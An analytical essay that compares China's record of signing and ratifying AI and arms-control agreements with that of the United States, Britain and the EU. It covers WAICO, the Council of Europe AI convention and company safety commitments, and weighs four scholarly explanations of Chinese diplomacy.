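Taken literally, the pattern claim is wrong about WAICO. China ratified this binding agreement in less than four months, before any other member.

The speed is weak evidence, though, because a long delay by the host would have embarrassed Beijing and discouraged the other signatories. China was similarly quick with the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, another body it proposed and hosts, signing the founding agreement in June 2015 and ratifying it a little over four months later.

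The treaty's content matters more than how quickly China ratified it. China strongly influenced the treaty's terms, which call for money and participation. A government would have ratified this agreement quickly whether it was determined to avoid limits on AI or open to them, so the ratification is almost no evidence of which position China holds.

After this vote, the pattern claim can be defended only as a claim about substantive limits. WAICO can't be used to test that narrower claim because it contains no such limits.

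The incident channel could become a better test than the treaty. A duty to report incidents would still be an institutional duty, leaving Chinese companies free to build what they like. But it would require Beijing to tell its main rival about failures in Chinese laboratories quickly, perhaps before it understood them. That would be a much greater sacrifice than paying dues to an organisation in Shanghai. If the United States offered a signed agreement with clear thresholds and deadlines, China's answer would be stronger evidence than its vote on WAICO.

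## Do other governments and companies behave differently?

Most governments accept nonbinding AI agreements sooner than binding ones, and the United States fits this pattern better than China does. Britain has a much stronger record on treaties in other fields, and the European Union has ratified an AI treaty that suits its existing law. Western companies have kept more of their voluntary promises than Chinese companies have, though unevenly.

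Supporters of the pattern claim mean it as a claim about China in particular, so it has to be tested against how others behave. If most states sign treaties quickly and ratify them slowly, China's doing the same is better evidence of how treaties work than of how China behaves. China's record is informative mainly where it differs from the records of other states with a similar choice.

### The same AI texts

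| Text | China | United States | Britain | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, Nov 2023 | Endorsed | Endorsed | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| Seoul ministers' statement, May 2024 | Stayed out | Signed | Signed | Signed |
| Council of Europe convention, opened Sep 2024 | Took no part | Signed, not ratified | Signed, not ratified | Ratified |
| Paris statement, Feb 2025 | Endorsed | Declined | Declined | Endorsed |
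| UN resolution 80/23 on nuclear command, Dec 2025 | Abstained | Voted against | Voted against | Has no vote |
| WAICO agreement, Jul 2026 | Ratified | Not a member | Not a member | Not a member |

The United States endorsed the Bletchley Declaration and signed the Seoul ministers' statement under President Biden. Under President Trump, it refused the Paris statement, then endorsed the even softer New Delhi declaration a year later. Britain made the same four choices, and its government also changed between the Seoul and Paris summits. Both countries refused the Paris statement even though it would have required almost nothing of them, so China is not unusual in refusing some non-binding texts.

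The American resolution at the UN did little to hold the United States to a policy. It echoed Biden's executive order on AI, which required developers of the most powerful models to report safety test results to the government. Trump revoked the order in January 2025, ten months after the General Assembly adopted the resolution. The United States thus dropped a binding rule much like the measures it had urged on other countries. This didn't breach the resolution, which lets each government choose its own measures. A year later, the United States also voted against appointing the UN's scientific panel on AI.

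China has changed its position less than the United States has. Its diplomats have repeated the main points of Xi's October 2023 initiative ever since, partly because China has had no change of leader. Its non-binding promises are therefore more predictable than American ones, but they don't require China to do any more.

### The same eleven treaties

The United States also has a weaker record than China on the eleven treaties examined earlier, while Britain has joined them all.

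| | China | United States | Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratified or acceded | 8 | 6 | 11 |
| Signed but never ratified | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Never signed | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The four treaties that the United States signed but never ratified are the covenant on economic, social and cultural rights, the CTBT, the Kyoto Protocol and the Arms Trade Treaty. It signed the last three within eight months of their opening for signature, so they fit the pattern of signing early and avoiding the obligation. China has done this only once, with the CTBT. The United States has also twice left the Paris Agreement, one of the six treaties it joined.

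China and the United States signed the Chemical Weapons Convention on the same day and ratified it on the same day 51 months later, so the wait doesn't suggest a reluctance particular to China. The two countries also signed and formally joined the Paris Agreement on the same days.

The CTBT is the closest comparison, because China and the United States both signed it the day it opened for signature and neither has ratified it. By then the United States had carried out more than 1,000 nuclear tests, compared with China's 45, and had not tested since September 1992. President Clinton sent the treaty to the Senate, which must approve treaties by a two-thirds majority. In October 1999, 48 senators voted for it and 51 against. No later president has brought it to a second vote, and in 2018 Trump's first administration said it would not seek ratification.

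The United States and China have both signed the CTBT but not ratified it. Clinton tried to get the treaty ratified and lost a Senate vote, while China's leaders face no legislature that could defeat them. China's failure to ratify is therefore better evidence of what its leaders want. The American refusal does give Beijing an excuse, since the treaty cannot enter into force without the United States.

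Nuclear powers can ratify the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. Britain and France signed it on the same day as China and ratified it in April 1998, about a year and a half later.

### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe's AI convention is a newer case, and most of the Western governments that signed it have not yet bound themselves by ratifying it. It opened for signature on 5 September 2024, and ten signatories signed that day, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*. Only the EU, which was one of the ten, has since ratified it.

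Albania became the 21st signatory on 15 June 2026, according to the Council of Europe (2026). The EU had ratified a month earlier. On 28 October, Bosnia and Herzegovina became the second to ratify, according to the October notice in the Council of Europe's *Recent Changes for Treaties* (2026). The November notice lists no further changes up to 9 November.

| Signatory | Signed | Ratified | Months after signing |
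|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Sep 2024 | May 2026 | 20 |
| Bosnia and Herzegovina | Dec 2025 | Oct 2026 | 10 |
| United States, Britain | Sep 2024 | No | 27 so far |
| Andorra, Georgia, Iceland, Israel, Moldova, Norway, San Marino | Sep 2024 | No | 27 so far |
| Canada, Japan | Feb 2025 | No | 21 so far |
| Eight others, including Switzerland, Ukraine and Uruguay | Nov 2024 to Jun 2026 | No | 5 to 25 so far |

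A wait of 27 months is not long for a treaty. The typical first-day signatory of the CTBT took about three and a half years to ratify it, so it is too early to accuse Britain or Norway of delaying ratification of the convention. The American case looks clearer, since Hoxtell judged in November 2025 that ratification under Trump was "highly unlikely".

The convention is not in force. It needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states, and the EU is not a member state. It therefore needs three more, at least two of them from member states. None of the EU's 27 countries has signed separately, so those two will probably come from outside the EU. If the fifth signatory ratified in December 2026, the convention would take effect on 1 April 2027.

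WAICO's founding agreement and this convention appear to be the only treaties devoted to AI. Their only known ratifications are by China, Bosnia and Herzegovina, and the EU. China is one of only two states known to have ratified an AI treaty in their own right, but this reflects the shortage of such treaties more than China's enthusiasm for them.

### What the convention requires

The convention asks more of its parties than WAICO does. Under the text from the Council of Europe (2024), each party must:

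- keep AI use by public authorities, and by companies acting for them, consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law
- assess and reduce AI's risks to these, and require testing before a system's first use "where appropriate"
- give people enough information to contest a decision that an AI system made or largely shaped, and a way to complain
- set up independent oversight
- report on what it has done within two years of joining

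For example, if a welfare office used an AI system to refuse benefits, an applicant would have to be able to find out how the system affected the decision and challenge it. That is a substantive limit on government, because an office may have to stop using a system that nobody can explain. But the convention doesn't ban any particular system. Each party only has to "assess the need" for a ban on uses that it considers incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

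The convention would do little about catastrophic risks. It excludes national defence and most research on unreleased systems, so a company could train a dangerous model in its laboratory without being covered. China's 2023 measures on generative AI have a similar gap. A party can also leave the convention on a little over three months' notice, while WAICO requires at least a year.

Western governments narrowed the convention before they signed it. Hoxtell reports that American negotiators would accept binding rules for public bodies but not for private companies, and that Britain, Canada and Japan backed that position. The EU wanted companies covered unless a government opted out. The final text requires each party to address the risks from private companies, but lets it either apply the convention's rules to those companies or take "other appropriate measures". Norway and the EU have chosen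 to apply the rules, and Ukraine has chosen other measures.

American officials wanted the convention to cover national security, partly so that countries such as China could not join without accepting limits on their security agencies. But the EU's member states wanted to keep national security out of the EU's own AI law, the AI Act, and the European Commission had no mandate to include it in the convention. The final text doesn't require parties to apply the convention to activities that protect national security, though those activities must still comply with international law.

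Governments commonly try to remove the parts of a treaty that would restrict them most. China did something similar when it proposed a ban on autonomous weapons that would cover almost no useful weapons. The United States won its main concession on a treaty and signed it, but still hasn't ratified it.

Ratification also required less of the EU than it might seem. According to Hoxtell, EU officials knew during the talks that complying with the AI Act would satisfy the convention. In its declaration on ratifying, the EU named the act as its means of applying the convention to companies. The European Parliament consented by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions, according to European Interest's *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Like China with WAICO, the EU ratified a treaty that it had helped to shape and that fitted its existing policy.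 But the EU's existing policy was a law with real limits on companies, while WAICO contains none.

### Companies and the White House commitments

American companies began making voluntary promises to their own government before the Seoul summit. Seven signed the White House commitments in July 2023, eight more that September, and Apple in July 2024. They promised, among other things, to test models for dangerous abilities, protect model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft, and label AI-generated images and sound.

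In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) checked how far the 16 companies had kept these promises. They turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company limits access to its model weights. Two researchers separately scored each company on each indicator, using what the companies had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest.

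The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, or 25 of the 30 indicators, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%. Apple came last with 13%. The companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, compared with 45% for those that signed that September.

Companies did worst at protecting model weights, averaging 17%, and 11 of the 16 scored zero. The paper also gives this average as 22.9%, which can't be right. If 11 companies scored zero and none of the other five met more than two of the three indicators, the average could not exceed 21%. Companies did best on labelling, averaging 92%, but half of them got full credit because they don't make image or sound models. The other half averaged 84%.

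A zero in this study doesn't prove that a company broke its promise, because the company may have done the work without publishing anything. Only one of the eight commitments required public reports. A high score is also weak evidence that a promise changed what a company did, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. For instance, every company got credit for describing its models' abilities, which also helps to sell the models. The same problem arises with China's pledges.

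### Western firms and the Seoul commitments

The study of the White House commitments included no Chinese companies, so the Seoul commitments allow a more direct comparison. The table uses METR's list to show which of the 20 signatories have published the safety framework they promised. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) gave the same total, 12 companies, in November 2025.

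| Home country | Signatories | Published a framework | Did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 11 | 9 | IBM, Inflection AI |
| South Korea | 2 | 1 | Samsung |
| United Arab Emirates | 2 | 1 | Technology Innovation Institute |
| Canada | 1 | 1 | – |
| France | 1 | 0 | Mistral AI |
| China | 3 | 0 | 01.AI, MiniMax, Zhipu |

IBM published a summary of its existing practices and Samsung published a framework for AI on its own devices, but METR doesn't count either as meeting the promise.

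Many companies were slow to keep the promise. In February 2025, just after the deadline, The Midas Project (2025), an American watchdog group, found that most of the original 16 signatories, including Meta, Mistral and xAI, had not fully kept it. Meta and xAI have since published frameworks that METR counts. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), more than half of the companies with frameworks announced them in 2025, so those announcements came either in the last six weeks before the deadline or after it.

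*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the 12 frameworks on 65 criteria and gave them low marks. The commitments were often too vague for outsiders to predict what a company would do or check whether it had kept its word. The Western companies have kept the promise to publish a framework better than the Chinese ones have, but it is much less clear that they would keep the promise to stop developing a dangerous model.

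### Where China still differs

The gap in published frameworks is unlikely to be due to chance alone. Eight of the 20 companies have no published framework, and a random eight would include all three Chinese companies only about 5% of the time. Late signing doesn't explain the gap either, because Nvidia and Magic joined at the same time as MiniMax and 01.AI and have published frameworks. But three companies are a very small sample, and Mistral, a leading European developer, hasn't published a framework either.

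China also stands out for declining the Seoul ministers' statement, which the United States, Britain and the EU all signed. It did sign the Paris statement, which was vaguer and required less, and which the United States and Britain refused. This difference supports the part of the claim about promises that require little, though two presidents with opposite views on regulation made the American choices.

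China is much less unusual in putting off binding obligations. The United States has left more of the eleven treaties unratified than China has, and most signatories of the Council of Europe convention have not ratified it. Like the EU, China has rules for AI companies that carry heavy fines, and China's apply nationally. American negotiators had no comprehensive federal law to work from during talks on the convention.

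The comparison on AI treaties is not quite fair to either side. Britain and the United States, unlike China, could sign the Council of Europe convention the day it opened for signature. China could ratify a treaty it had proposed itself.

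## Why does China sign what it signs?

Scholars have four main explanations for why China joins some agreements and avoids others. China may want benefits without giving up much, care about its image, respond to American pressure, or bargain according to how good its alternatives are. Each explains part of the AI record. The first fits the most signatures, but it is so loose that few signatures could contradict it. The research behind these explanations is mainly about arms control, international law and finance, so applying it to AI takes some guesswork.

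### The most gain for the least obligation

Samuel Kim, a political scientist who studied China's conduct at the United Nations, is often associated with the view that China seeks the most gain for the least obligation. He came close to this view in 1994, when he called China's behaviour in the UN system in the 1980s "system-maintaining and system-exploiting", a phrase quoted in Revista IDEES's *China's multilateral diplomacy*. China had stopped trying to overturn the system and was using it to develop its economy.

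According to *The Development of International Law in Post-Mao China* (Kim 1987), Chinese diplomats insist on agreeing general principles first, then apply them flexibly. In the talks over Hong Kong, China refused to discuss practical matters until Britain accepted that China would regain sovereignty over the whole territory, including the power to administer it. Yet the final agreement promised Hong Kong its own courts, its own customs territory and wide autonomy, which Kim thought came close to dividing sovereignty.

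Economic needs could also lead China to change a principle. It had refused to honour the debts of the governments before the 1949 revolution. In June 1987 it settled British claims over those debts, which allowed it to sell bonds in London.

If Kim is right, China can be expected to endorse AI texts made up of general principles, lead those whose benefits it can direct, and refuse those that turn a principle into a test that other governments can apply. The record matches all three predictions. China endorsed the Bletchley and Paris texts, led the UN resolution on capacity-building, and stayed out of the Seoul ministers' statement on risk thresholds. It also softened Xi's attack on sanctions to win support for the UN resolution.

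China will probably accept a binding agreement if the duties are light, as they are in WAICO, or if it gets something its economy needs. The second possibility is untested. Washington could offer advanced chips in return for a binding limit on AI, but it has kept chips out of the talks.

This explanation is too flexible, because anyone can adjust the gains and obligations after the fact. If someone objects that China didn't sign the Seoul statement even though it offered credit for little effort, we can reply that its thresholds were a bigger burden than they looked, but a reply like that could explain any refusal. The explanation also isn't specific to China, since it fits the EU's ratification of the Council of Europe convention equally well.

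### Image and socialisation

Alastair Iain Johnston, in *Social States*, studied Chinese diplomats in four arms control and security forums between 1980 and 2000. He concluded that growing contact with foreign counterparts led China to accept commitments that restricted it more. He describes three processes:

- mimicking: newcomers copy what others do
- social influence: a government seeks approval and tries to avoid criticism
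- persuasion: officials change their minds

The test-ban treaty is a good example of social influence. Gill and Medeiros, in *Foreign and Domestic Influences on China's Arms Control and Nonproliferation Policies*, write that China signed despite deep reservations among its military scientists. After France stopped testing in January 1996, China was the only country still testing. Japan had suspended grant aid over a Chinese test in May 1995, and three Central Asian neighbours had formally protested. When China announced its moratorium, it said it was responding partly to appeals from countries without nuclear weapons. This makes it more likely that the test-ban talks changed what China did, and that signing was a real concession.

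If this view is right, China should endorse AI texts that most countries support, especially developing countries, and lead where it can win their admiration. It should refuse only when many other countries also refuse, and accept a binding limit when refusing would leave it isolated. The summit endorsements fit this pattern, and so does China's refusal of the 2026 declaration on military AI, which most of the countries present also declined to endorse on the day. The AIIA commitments look like mimicking, since some of their wording is identical to wording in the Seoul text.

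The Seoul ministers' statement fits Johnston's theory badly, because China didn't sign it although most of the Bletchley countries did, including several large developing ones. The landmine ban is a similar case, and Olson (2012) mentions it as possible evidence against the theory in *Challenging the Predominant Modes of Thought*, a review of Johnston's book. Olson also points out that Johnston relied largely on anonymous interviews from 1996 to 2001. China was a relative newcomer then. Its share of the UN's regular budget rose from less than 1% in 1995 to 12% in 2019, according to Revista IDEES, and a government that pays so much may worry less about fitting in.

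Concern for its image can also lead China to make symbolic gestures. In August 1995 a forum of Asia-Pacific governments encouraged its members to publish defence policy statements. Three months later China issued a 34-page paper on arms control, but Gill and Medeiros note that most of the information in it was already public. China's AI action plans may serve a similar purpose. Such gestures can become sincere, though. The China scholar David Lampton, quoted in Revista IDEES, thought that "tactical adaptation" may slowly turn into learning.

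### American pressure

*Integrating a Rising Power into Global Nonproliferation Regimes* (Medeiros, 2002) examines two decades of talks between the United States and China about nuclear and missile exports. In the early 1980s, Chinese organisations exported nuclear equipment without international safeguards, and China gave Pakistan's nuclear weapons programme extensive help. By the early 2000s, China's nuclear exports were few and under safeguards, though it was still helping missile programmes in Pakistan and Iran.

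Medeiros argues that American incentives and penalties played a large part in this change. How well they worked depended on whether China accepted the principle at stake, whether its bureaucracy could carry out the promise, and what else its leaders wanted from foreign policy. His later book, *Reluctant Restraint*, also gives American diplomacy a significant and lasting role.

According to Medeiros, China's policy on weapons exports developed in five steps. China accepted the principles, joined agreements, complied with them, wrote them into domestic regulations, and finally supported international efforts. On catastrophic risks from AI, China has clearly taken only the first step. The order can vary, though, because China regulated chatbots at home before it endorsed the Bletchley Declaration.

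If AI follows the same course, China should agree to what Washington seeks persistently and at a high level, particularly where Beijing already accepts the principle. Three cases fit:

- Xi agreed with Biden that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons.
- China co-sponsored the American resolution after months of lobbying.
- It accepted an AI incident channel within a week of the American proposal.

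American pressure explains some of China's agreements with Washington but much less of its other diplomacy, and it does little to explain when China will lead. China stayed out of the American declaration on military AI, endorsed the Paris statement when Washington refused to, and founded WAICO without the United States.

Medeiros found that many Chinese officials and experts came to see some of the promises won this way as political commitments that depended on the overall relationship with the United States. When Washington pursued missile defence, which Beijing saw as a threat to its security, China became less willing to support arms control. A promise to warn Washington about AI incidents could lapse in the same way during a dispute over Taiwan or chips.

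### Alternatives and bargaining power

Kastner, Pearson and Rector (2016), in *Invest, Hold Up, or Accept?*, explain China's behaviour by its bargaining position in each field. They ask how good China's alternatives are if it doesn't support a set of international rules, and whether the rules can work without China.

| China's alternatives | Can the rules work without China? | What China does |
|---|---|---|
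| Poor | Either | Invests in the rules |
| Good | Yes | Free-rides on other countries' efforts |
| Good | No | Threatens to withhold support until it wins concessions |

They apply this to North Korea's nuclear programme and the regulation of international finance. Their later book also considers the alternatives open to established powers, according to the Graduate Institute's *E-book of the Week* (2020). Those alternatives matter for AI because a United States confident of staying ahead without an agreement would have little reason to make concessions to win China's support.

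Limits on the most advanced AI would probably fail without China, because its companies could go on building while others stopped. China also seems to have fairly good alternatives to an agreement, since it has capable developers, its own regulations and customers abroad. One would therefore expect it to demand something in return for joining, most likely access to chips. One would expect it to free-ride on safety research, which other countries can do without it, and to lead on help for developing countries only if it has no better way to win markets and allies.

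The evidence on whether China withholds agreement to win concessions is mixed. At Bletchley and at the UN, Chinese officials complained about American restrictions, but China supported both texts without getting those restrictions lifted. It also accepted the incident channel while chips were not up for negotiation. Since these agreements required little, Beijing may have seen nothing worth bargaining over. A proposal for real limits would better test whether it holds out for concessions.

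The prediction also depends on how dangerous Chinese leaders think AI is. If they believe an uncontrolled system could threaten the Communist Party's rule, they would do badly without an agreement, and China should put effort into one. If they think this danger is remote, they would do well enough without one. Two analysts who accept the same theory could therefore expect opposite behaviour because they disagree about what Chinese leaders believe.

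### Is China trying to rewrite global rules?

Researchers who directly study China's AI diplomacy disagree more about its aims than about its methods. Basu (2026), in *China's Pivot on Global AI*, argues that China used to seek influence mainly by exporting equipment, such as 5G networks and facial recognition systems, and now also wants to reshape the rules to favour state control. In Basu's view, the two efforts help each other because exports increase China's power over the countries that buy them, and diplomacy makes its approach look legitimate. For example, a Chinese language model might censor discussion of the right to protest in any country that uses it.

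*China’s AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership* (Wong and Fedasiuk, 2026) puts more weight on commercial gain. If other countries adopt standards like China's, Chinese companies can export their models more easily, while American companies face higher costs. Cheap Chinese models that anyone can download may help entrench those standards.

The best evidence for both arguments is how much China has led. It followed Xi's 2023 initiative with a UN resolution, an action plan and WAICO. Basu expects Beijing to use WAICO to build agreement among its members, then coordinate their positions at the UN. Foot and Haug's *Towards a UN with Chinese characteristics?* finds a similar pattern across the UN system, where China prefers control by governments to more independent UN bureaucracies, though its influence varies greatly by subject.

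But China can lead other countries without persuading them. Basu wrote in May 2026 that developing countries used Chinese products and attended Chinese seminars without endorsing Beijing's vision or its proposed institutions. The WAICO agreement, signed two months later, made the point about institutions out of date, but a country can join for the training without wanting Chinese-style censorship. The texts also contain little that is distinctively authoritarian. China's UN resolution repeats American language on human rights, and WAICO's treaty sets no rules on what AI models may say.

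Some of China's growing influence also comes from American choices. Basu notes that the Trump administration began 2026 by leaving two international groups that worked on digital rights and cyber policy. One problem with the commercial argument is that cheap models would probably spread without any diplomacy. It would be stronger if countries had adopted Chinese standards through WAICO, but the organisation isn't running yet.

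Senator Bernie Sanders hosted a panel where two Chinese experts spoke by video. Wong and Fedasiuk describe it as part of Beijing's diplomatic offensive, while MIRI took what appears to be the same panel as a promising sign. The experts could be sincere and still be useful to Beijing, so their remarks don't settle which view is right.

### Is China becoming more serious about safety?

Scott Singer and his colleagues at the Carnegie Endowment see growing concern about safety among influential Chinese experts, but are unsure how much it influences the government. AI Frontiers takes a similar view. Its best evidence is the Shanghai AI Laboratory's testing in 2025, which covered dangers that Chinese researchers had done little work on before, such as deception by AI systems and help with weapons of mass destruction. The safety framework of September 2026 includes a principle on preventing loss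 of control, which suggests that official attention has grown since then.

AI Frontiers also gives the main reason for doubt, which is that China puts safety second to AI development and economic growth. At the UN in 2025, Premier Li Qiang announced another programme of international cooperation, this one on spreading AI through the economy. The lack of binding rules on catastrophic risks also suggests that safety comes second.

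In March 2025 the United States put the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a member of the association, on a trade blacklist. The listing probably discourages scientific exchanges, though it doesn't forbid them. Limited contact with American researchers is therefore weak evidence that Chinese institutions don't want it.

### Beijing's own account

Beijing says it wants the UN to be the main channel for AI governance and every country to share in AI's benefits. Its 2024 resolution and its training courses for officials from developing countries are the best evidence that it means this.

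WAICO doesn't fit this account well, because China founded it through a separate treaty and put it in Shanghai. In his 2023 initiative, Xi had called for governments to discuss an international AI body within the UN. China can reply that WAICO supports the UN's work, and nothing in WAICO's treaty prevents that. But Beijing seems to prefer the UN when its position there is strong, and to use other forums when they suit it better. Its emphasis on development also helps Chinese companies looking for customers, though the emphasis may still be sincere.

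### China's reply to the calls for a slowdown

In September 2026, American technology leaders called for slower AI development. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, published an essay that warned of grave risks and described AI as a race between democratic and authoritarian regimes. Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun responded on 14 September by condemning "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" (Lim, 2026, *China is ready to address AI risks, just not on US terms*).

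Guo was milder the next day, when a reporter asked about the calls to slow down and how China assessed AI's risks. According to Xinhua, he said that no single country or company could develop effective solutions alone, and that China took AI's risks seriously and gave equal emphasis to development and security. He also repeated China's support for the UN's role. He didn't say whether China would slow down, or what it would want in return.

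Lim thinks Beijing will address the risks if it gets an equal part in setting the standards. The incident channel, which China accepted less than two weeks later, supports this. But accepting a channel for warnings doesn't show that China would accept a slowdown on equal terms, because the channel doesn't slow AI development. Guo's claim of equal emphasis is hard to reconcile with the new safety framework, which puts innovation first.

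Guo's reply is only weak evidence that China would reject a slowdown. The calls came from American companies, which can't commit their government, and Amodei's essay cast China as the opponent in a race. Any of the four explanations could account for a cautious answer. It would be much stronger evidence if the United States formally offered a deal with the same limits on both sides and a way to check them, and China clearly refused.

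### What would separate the explanations?

The explanations lead to the most similar expectations for agreements that require little, which make up most of China's AI record. They differ more on cases that haven't happened yet. The table shows what each explanation would lead us to expect from China.

| Event | Benefits at little cost (Kim) | Image (Johnston) | American pressure (Medeiros) | Bargaining position (Kastner and colleagues) |
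|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington offers chips in return for a binding limit on advanced AI | Accepts if the chips are worth more than the limit | The offer matters little | Accepts, especially if it already agrees with the principle | Accepts, perhaps after asking for more |
| Most developing countries join a strict AI safety treaty that Washington rejects | Stays out if the limits are costly | Joins | Has little reason to join | Stays out while its alternatives are good |
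| Relations with Washington collapse | Keeps promises that still benefit it | Keeps promises that other countries care about | Suspends promises it made to Washington | Changes course only if its alternatives change |
| A Chinese AI system causes a disaster | Accepts new duties if they bring useful help | Moves if foreign criticism grows | Moves if Washington presses | Invests in shared rules, since having none now looks worse |

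The second case would be the best test of whether image matters, because China would be giving something up to please countries other than the United States. The 2025 UN vote on nuclear command systems was a small version of that case. China abstained although most countries voted in favour, which counts somewhat against the image explanation. But no nuclear-armed state supported the resolution, so China wasn't isolated among the powers it compares itself with.

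Domestic law would help to show whether Beijing's concern about safety is growing. If it required Chinese companies to test for catastrophic risks and stop when a model failed, it would burden them for a modest diplomatic reward. If WAICO's first programmes mainly promote Chinese products and technical standards, Wong and Fedasiuk's argument will look stronger. Joint safety testing that foreign experts could check would be harder to explain as salesmanship.

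Interviews could reveal more than another list of signatures. Johnston asked officials how China had reached its decisions, and researchers could ask the same about the Seoul ministers' statement. If Chinese officials objected to the thresholds themselves, that would support Kim's explanation, but if they wanted a concession that Britain and South Korea refused, that would support Kastner and colleagues' explanation.
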